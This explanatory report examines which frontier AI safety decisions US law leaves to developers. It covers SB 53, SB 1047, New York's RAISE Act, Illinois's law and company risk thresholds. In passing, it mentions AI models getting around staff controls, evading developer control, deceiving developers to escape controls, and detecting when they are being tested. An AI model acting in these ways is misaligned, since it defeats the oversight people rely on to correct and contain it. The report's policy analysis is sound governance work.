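# Which AI safety decisions are left to developers, and why

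## The decisions between training and release, and the laws that touch them

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and controls its release. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. From the start of training until the model goes out of service, the developer makes decisions that affect other people's safety, such as what to test, how much risk to accept, who may use the model, and when to switch it off. In the United States, developers make nearly all of these decisions themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, roughly the most capable models of their time, but these laws mostly require developers to explain their decisions. The European Union's AI Act adds duties for developers that offer models in the EU.

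### One model, from training to shutdown

A developer first chooses how large a model to train and whether to start while safety problems with its earlier models are unresolved. It can also stop a training run if early results look worrying.

Staff can use a working version of a model inside the company, often well before release, to write code or help with research. The developer decides how early to allow this, for which tasks, and with how much access to the company's systems. A model can already do damage at this stage, for instance by getting around the controls staff have placed on it.

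When testing a model, the developer decides which dangers to look for (such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computers), how much time to spend, and whether outsiders take part. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harmful or forbidden things. If they fail, the model may be safe, or they may not have tried hard enough, so somebody also has to decide when to stop.

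To decide whether to release the model, somebody has to compare its test results with a standard of acceptable risk, and usually the developer wrote that standard too. The standard is commonly a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Most of the other decisions depend on where the developer sets that threshold and how much evidence it wants that a model falls below it.

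A developer decides whether to release a model to everyone or only to a few chosen organizations, and which requests the model should refuse. It decides separately whether to publish the weights. If it does, anyone can download the model, run it and retrain it, including to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

If the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on machines it controls, it can monitor use, and it decides how closely to do so and how to respond to misuse. When something goes wrong, the developer decides whether the event is serious enough to report, to whom and how fast, except where a statute specifies this. Finally, it decides when to restrict the model or shut it down. After an open-weight release, the developer can still close its own service, but it can't shut down copies that others have downloaded.

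### Why silence in the law leaves the decision with the developer

A private company may do anything the law does not forbid. Legislators have reversed that rule for some products. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. AI developers face no general requirement of this kind, and they need no license to train or release a model. If no statute sets how long testing must last, the developer decides and does not have to explain its decision to anyone.

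The federal government still does not regulate the development of frontier models, according to the think tank Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to new models, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting regime. Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

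From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement creates a register of companies, although it resembles a license. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same. Neither statute requires the statement to cover the model's safety or provides for refusing a filing because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

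A statute can also mention a decision and still leave it to the developer. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. The text doesn't list required thresholds or set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

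All three statutes leave existing legal duties in force, and a developer whose model injures someone may have to defend a lawsuit. But such a lawsuit normally follows the injury, well after the developer has made the decisions described above.

### Four levels of public control

Most of the recent legislation on frontier models falls between leaving developers accountable to nobody and having the government give them orders. Four levels are enough to sort these arrangements.

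- *Free choice.* No rule requires the developer to do or say anything about the decision. Example: under the three state laws, a developer with $400 million in revenue may decide for itself whether to test a new model for help with biological weapons, and need not publish the answer.
- *Disclosure duty.* The developer decides, but must publish or report its decision, and may have to keep to what it published. Example: a large developer in California sets its own capability thresholds and must publish how it does so.
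- *Outside check.* The developer decides, but an independent party must examine the decision. Example: from 2028 a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to review its compliance with the state's law.
- *Public decision.* A public authority sets the standard or can order the outcome. Example, so far only a proposal: a draft Senate bill would give the federal government power to block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

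California's SB 53 uses a disclosure duty to make developers' voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer that fails to comply with its own published document risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though the developer still decides what to promise. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly described the law as a "very light-touch approach" centered on transparency, and Brookings, a research institute in Washington, observed that much of it codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. For those companies, the main change is that dropping a practice now has legal consequences.

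The same decision can be at different levels for different companies, because the state laws sort developers by size.

### Whom the state laws cover, and from when

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 and is the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The legislature did so in March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026.

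The Illinois law delays two duties until January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. These are the annual audit and the frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer describes how it identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as starting in 2027. But incident reports, reports published at release and summaries of the risk from internal use also start then, because the statute gives no later date for them. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarize risk assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require, though in practice a large developer will already have one for California.

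The three legislatures used nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes further training by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, so coverage begins during training. A company that only fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, with little computing of its own, appears to fall outside that definition.

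A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A frontier developer with little revenue of its own therefore counts as large if its group's revenue is above $500 million.

New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The geographic limit will rarely matter for commercial developers, because they operate nationwide. For the same reason, Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

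### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the three statutes define in almost identical words. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model. What the developer does must also stand to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

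- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition has three exclusions. The first is information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A model's answer is therefore excluded if a chemistry textbook contains the same instructions, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, and the third is harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate clause excludes losses in the value of shares from the damage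 total.

These limits may exclude some serious harms. If criminals direct a model step by step through a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage, the attack seems to fall outside the definition because humans supervised the model throughout, unless it also escaped someone's control. If a chatbot contributes to sixty deaths in sixty unrelated conversations, no single incident reaches the figure of 50, and the deaths may not have involved any of the listed kinds of conduct.

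The figures also specify only the size of the harm. The statutes set no numerical threshold for likelihood, only the words "foreseeable and material", so a developer that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident must decide for itself whether that is too high.

### Three invented developers

Suppose three hypothetical companies do business in all three states. Alder has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $600 million in revenue last year. Birch used the same amount of computing but had $400 million in revenue. Cedar had $600 million in revenue and trained its largest model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. Their duties follow from the statutes' texts and agree with the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

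| Duty | Where, and from when | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | California 2026, New York 2027, Illinois 2028 | Yes | No | No |
| Publish basic facts about each new model at release | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Yes | No | No |
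| Send the state summaries of assessed risk from internal use | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | California 2026, Illinois 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
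| File a disclosure statement | New York and Illinois 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois 2028 | Yes | No | No |

Alder has every duty in the table, while Birch's duties are much lighter. Birch must publish basic facts, including the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It can do this without testing for dangerous abilities, as long as it makes no misleading claims about catastrophic risk. In all three statutes, the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers, so an attorney general could not use them against Birch over a missing report. Safety staff in California could still go to court if Birch retaliated against them.

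Cedar has no duties under the three laws, even though its revenue is the same as Alder's, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the computing test. These laws leave every decision from training to shutdown to Cedar, though the EU AI Act may apply if it offers the model in Europe. If Cedar trained the same model with another 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26, and Cedar would immediately take on all of Alder's duties, apart from a 90-day grace period for the Illinois audit.

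California's legislators knew that the computing test could miss some dangerous models. They wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions, but the legislature does not have to follow its advice.

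## How these decisions came to rest with developers

AI developers inherited the freedom of software companies. Aircraft manufacturers and drug companies need federal approval before they can sell a new product, but most software has never needed it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it did not need any American agency's permission and decided for itself that the model was safe enough.

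Developers also wrote the first rules. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, told California legislators in a letter of July 23 that its Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old and the first document of its type in the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, had followed with their own. No American statute then required such a document.

### Promises, and an executive order that lasted fifteen months

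The White House first asked companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to test new models before release with outside help, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The commitments listed risks to test for, such as biological and cyber risks, but did not define what result would count as a failure, and they set no penalty for companies that broke them.

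President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense. Companies had to describe the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming. The order did not require them to disclose this to the public, and it gave no agency the power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, but the state bills kept the 10^26 figure.

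Sixteen companies also promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks defining the level of risk they would regard as intolerable. They would not develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. As written, this commitment goes further than any American statute in force. But each company chooses its own threshold, runs the tests and judges the results, and the governments that hosted the summit endorsed that arrangement.

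### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature tried to give the state final authority over these decisions. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer, before training, to secure the model against theft, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and adopt a written safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties from weapons, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime by a loosely supervised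 model that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

The central clause prohibited release, and most internal use, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm. The bill did not say how probable a harm had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable. The developer would have made that judgment first, and the attorney general could have challenged it in court, in some cases before anyone suffered harm. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

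An earlier version of the bill went further and created a Frontier Model Division, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as a state office that would issue standards and best practices sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks. In a July letter, Anthropic asked legislators to abolish the division, remove most enforcement that could take place before harm occurred, and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. Anthropic argued that companies should have to publish a protocol, but that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". In exchange, it proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if a weak protocol had materially contributed to it.

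Wiener accepted part of this. The August amendments removed the division, and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* records that "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", an easier standard to meet. In a second letter, dated August 21, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill halfway between its own version and the original. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still disliked the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

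Other companies wanted no bill. OpenAI wrote that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that Congress should act instead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted less innovation and investment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature. Two California Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), objected that the tests and standards the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". They also feared that developers would stop publishing weights, and that the few large firms subject to the bill would gain influence over their regulator. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

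The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate passed it by 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so the public might feel safe while a smaller model did the damage; that it ignored whether anyone used the model in a risky setting; and that it lacked an empirical basis. The first objection is hard to reconcile with SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 selects models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most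 duties. A badly placed threshold may matter less when the duties are light, but Newsom did not argue that in his message.

The legislature also narrowed SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025, an analysis for a California State Assembly committee proposed yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

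### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own binding standard on June 12, 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. As introduced, the bill also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It had lost both provisions by the time it passed, but the text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

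A New York governor can offer to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe how actively Governor Kathy Hochul has used these "chapter amendments" instead of vetoes. In December 2025 she returned the RAISE Act with its entire text replaced by a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Lapowsky first reported this in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an...*, citing two people who had seen the draft.

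AI companies had been urging Governor Kathy Hochul to bring New York's AI bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lapowsky adds that a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. The week Hochul proposed her draft, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running advertisements against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. Hochul's office denied that donations influence her decisions, and Bores had also held a fundraiser that brought her $250,000. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The bill's "unreasonable risk" standard is vague, but her draft deleted it when she could have asked for a more specific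 one.

Legislators won some concessions before Hochul signed the bill on December 19, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists three: a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new state office to oversee developers, and a duty to describe "in detail" how a developer handles risks, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Legislators did not win back the release ban. The amending bill, New York State Senate (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

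### The four texts compared

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* compares SB 53 with the first version of the RAISE Act. The comparison below adds SB 1047 and the rewritten RAISE Act.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as rewritten (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers that trained such a model and spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 |
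| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | No rule | No rule |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework | As in SB 53 |
| Evidence of testing | Records that let others repeat the tests | Records that let others repeat the tests | Published summaries of the developer's assessments | As in SB 53 |
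| Ability to shut the model down | Required | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
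| Court order to comply | Yes | Yes | No provision | No provision |

Neither of the defeated texts specified which tests developers had to run or what score was too dangerous. They differ from the surviving laws mainly in who has the final say. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a developer that released a model after careless testing could have had to defend the release before a judge. Under SB 53, it has to do so only if it broke its own framework or misled the public.

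The penalties differ by more than the table shows. For a model with a computing cost of $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

The incidents that developers must report also changed. The first RAISE Act covered the theft of weights, or a model acting on its own, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The rewritten act requires reports only after harm has occurred, as Lapowsky says, except when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

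### Why the binding standards failed

In both California and New York, large majorities of legislators voted for a binding standard and the governor stopped it. SB 1047 passed California's Assembly with five votes fewer than the 54 needed to override a veto. New York's bill originally passed both houses with more than two-thirds of the vote, enough for an override if the votes held, but its sponsors negotiated. Any explanation of these outcomes therefore has to account for the decisions of Governors Newsom and Hochul, not just the behavior of lawmakers in general.

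Developers know more than anyone else about their models, but this seems to explain only part of why these decisions were left to them. Anthropic's August letter claimed that AI companies are better placed than most others to find out which practices prevent harm. Governors acting on this view would have left technical content to developers, required more information from them, and kept any rule that takes no special knowledge to write. The laws they signed do only the first two. Requiring a shutdown switch or a yearly audit takes little expertise, and courts judge whether risks are reasonable in many other industries. SB 1047 had also left the choice of tests to developers, but Newsom vetoed it.

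A related explanation, that the technology moves too fast for statutes, fits California poorly. Newsom called adaptability "critical" when he vetoed SB 1047, but that bill was more adaptable than SB 53, which he signed. SB 1047 told a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, while SB 53 leaves its thresholds to the legislature. The explanation fits New York somewhat better, because the state's new office may add reporting and publication requirements without a new act.

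Newsom also said he wanted evidence first, and he commissioned a study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) took no position on any bill. It adopted the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report: rules made early may prove useless or unnecessary, but rules delayed until there is proof may come too late. It recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party evaluation, under the motto "trust but verify".

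If missing evidence was the obstacle to stricter rules, the rules should tighten as evidence arrives. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of risks from biological and other weapons, and of models escaping control, had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and models could often detect that they were being tested. Three months after their report, Newsom signed a law with no release standard and no mandatory outside evaluation. A defender of the evidence argument can answer that the report still called the evidence inconclusive, and that disclosure laws are a way to collect more. But that defender would then have to accept stricter rules if the disclosures revealed serious risks. The evidence argument also explains little about New York, where Hochul objected to vagueness rather than missing evidence.

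The surviving texts largely resemble what companies asked for, as we would expect if lobbying decided the matter. SB 53 follows Anthropic's July 2024 proposal in letting the company write its own protocol, punishing dishonesty and broken promises, allowing 15 days for incident reports and creating no new regulator. It leaves out the liability clause, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, so developers got a lighter law on that point than one of them had requested. City & State attributes significant changes in SB 53 to pressure from AI developers. In New York, Hochul's first draft gave companies the text they had recommended. It went further than even the state's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, wanted, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language, according to Lapowsky's anonymous sources. However, the 72-hour deadline survived in New York. We also cannot tell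 from a match between requests and results whether the companies pressured the governors or persuaded them.

Fear of losing business is a more plausible explanation for California's decision than for New York's. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for protecting the state's position as a global hub. New York had less to lose, and developers could not have escaped the RAISE Act by leaving, because it covered any model deployed in the state.

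Rivalry with China explains even less. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* reports a letter in which OpenAI warned that state rules would weaken America's lead. But the first version of the RAISE Act covered developers with little revenue and models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Its supporters expected both provisions to catch Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Governor Hochul's draft removed both provisions, which a governor worried mainly about China would have kept.

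On this evidence, company pressure and concern for local business best explain which clauses were removed, while developers' greater knowledge explains the form of what remained. Existing law also mattered. Because it did not require approval for new models, supporters of a standard had to win over two chambers and a governor, while their opponents needed only the governor. If approval had already been required, the companies would have needed a majority to remove the requirement.

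### Should developers keep these decisions?

The best defence of the present arrangement comes from experience with the early frameworks. Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. A company can fix such a document in weeks, but every developer must follow a faulty law until the legislature passes another act. Anthropic warned that detailed requirements could lock the whole industry into poor practices. Separate frameworks also let companies try different methods and copy the ones that work.

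Critics reply that the developer has a stake in the decision, because it earns money from a release while most of the damage in a catastrophe would fall on other people. Wiener complained after the veto that corporations were "making critical decisions that affect the safety and welfare of the public" (quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). Anthropic had conceded much of this in its July letter, writing that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

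The California Report similarly concluded that an industry's expertise is worth using, but that someone outside the industry should check its claims. It cited tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, whose internal documents had recorded the risks of climate change. The report said explicitly that it was not attributing the same motives to AI developers.

The argument that developers' policies are easy to correct is also weaker than it looks, because a developer can loosen its framework as easily as it can improve it. Revising a policy after a disaster doesn't help the victims, so the argument works only for mistakes that are found early.

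The defence does support letting developers design the tests and write the first draft of the rules. SB 1047 allowed them to do both, then had an auditor examine the work and a court settle disputes. Anthropic, which opposed prescriptive rules at the time, wrote in August 2024 that they could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years, and the two-year mark passed in August 2026.

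## Setting the threshold of acceptable risk, and changing it later

Under the three state laws, each large developer sets its own capability thresholds and writes them into its frontier AI framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve companies that have published such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

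### From a worry to a threshold

Developers first choose which harms to plan for, and their choices differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's SB 53, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public, and loss of control over a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models that people rely on heavily, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called that omission odd, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document for SB 53.

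Next the developer describes an ability that would make the harm more likely. A usable description specifies who the model would help, what they could then do, and what they could have done without it. "Someone might use the model to make a pathogen" is too vague to test. OpenAI's middle tier for biology covers help for people with a basic technical background who want to create a known biological or chemical threat, and compares that help with the tools available in 2021.

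The fixed year matters because each new model might add only a little to what a novice can do. If the developer compared each model with the one before, none might ever cross the threshold, even if the tenth could guide a novice through the whole process. The tenth would clearly cross it if the developer compared it with the tools of 2021.

Testing directly whether a model can help a novice make a weapon would be unsafe, so staff choose indirect tests, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and decide what score would suggest the model has the ability. OpenAI sets in advance the levels of performance that would suggest a model has reached a threshold, but does not disclose them in its framework. A low score can help rule the ability out. After a high score, the company considers further evidence, such as red-teaming by experts, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the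 totality of available evidence".

Anthropic moved in the same direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests named in advance and began asking staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Such judgment can account for better evidence, but it gives outsiders less to check. If a company publishes a passing score of 60%, anyone can see that a model scoring 65% is above it.

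Last, the developer attaches safeguards to the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy that the company keeps alongside the new one, bars release of a model with "High" ability until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with "Critical" ability also needs safeguards during development. Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

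### The ability to do harm and the chance of harm

A risk threshold specifies how likely a harm is allowed to be, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. Suppose a company tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an event that kills 1,000 people. That is an average of 0.1 expected deaths a year (1,000 × 1/10,000), although in nearly every year nobody would die and very rarely 1,000 people would.

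To estimate the risk that a model's ability creates, the developer needs several other estimates. For example, ten groups a year might try to make a biological weapon with the model's help. Each might have a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the safeguards, and the model might add 1 in 1,000 to the chance of success of any group that does. The yearly chance of an attack that the model made possible would then be about 10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, which is 1 in 10,000. If a new model added 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the safeguards would have to become ten times harder to get past for the risk to stay the same.

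A capability threshold concerns only the last of those three numbers, so a developer that tracks only that threshold will miss a rise in the number of attackers. The total risk also depends on the number of developers. If five companies each tolerate 0.1 expected deaths a year, together they tolerate 0.5, and no one has decided whether that total is acceptable.

Regulators in older industries put numbers on acceptable risk. The Federal Aviation Administration requires makers of large aircraft to show that a catastrophic system failure is "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Its staff also use a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The nuclear figures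 are goals rather than legal limits, but they give the company and the regulator a common number to debate.

No American AI law sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the leading developers have not set one either. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its framework forbids release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but doesn't define that level as a probability. Anthropic rates risks in words. In August 2026 it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader can't tell from the words alone whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million.

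Developers have a fair reason to be cautious about numbers, because an estimate for AI-assisted pandemics would rest on guesses like the ones above, whereas aircraft engineers can draw on decades of failure records. But this mainly makes risk hard to measure. A company can still state what chance of disaster it would accept, and it implicitly sets one with every release.

### Five frameworks on biological weapons

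The table compares the thresholds that five developers have set for biological weapons. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the versions those companies published in 2025.

| Developer and document | What counts as crossing the threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
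| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | The model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario that Meta has identified | Senior managers |
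| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | The model, with its safeguards, answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | xAI, which assigns staff to own each risk |

Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a higher threshold. Anthropic's applies to a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. OpenAI's applies to a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

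The first two entries are similar, and neither company specifies how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Two careful people could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets the threshold. When OpenAI introduced nearly the same wording in 2025, AI Lab Watch wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the threshold was unclear.

Meta's wording is harder to meet because of the word "uniquely". If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's model arguably does not uniquely enable anything, even though it gives an attacker a second source. xAI's threshold is the easiest for an outsider to check, but it measures only how often the safeguards fail, not what the answers would enable. A model that answered four of every hundred restricted questions would pass, even if those four answers were decisive.

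In every row of the table, people inside the company decide. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

### Deciding that a model has crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard this decision can be. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

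In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

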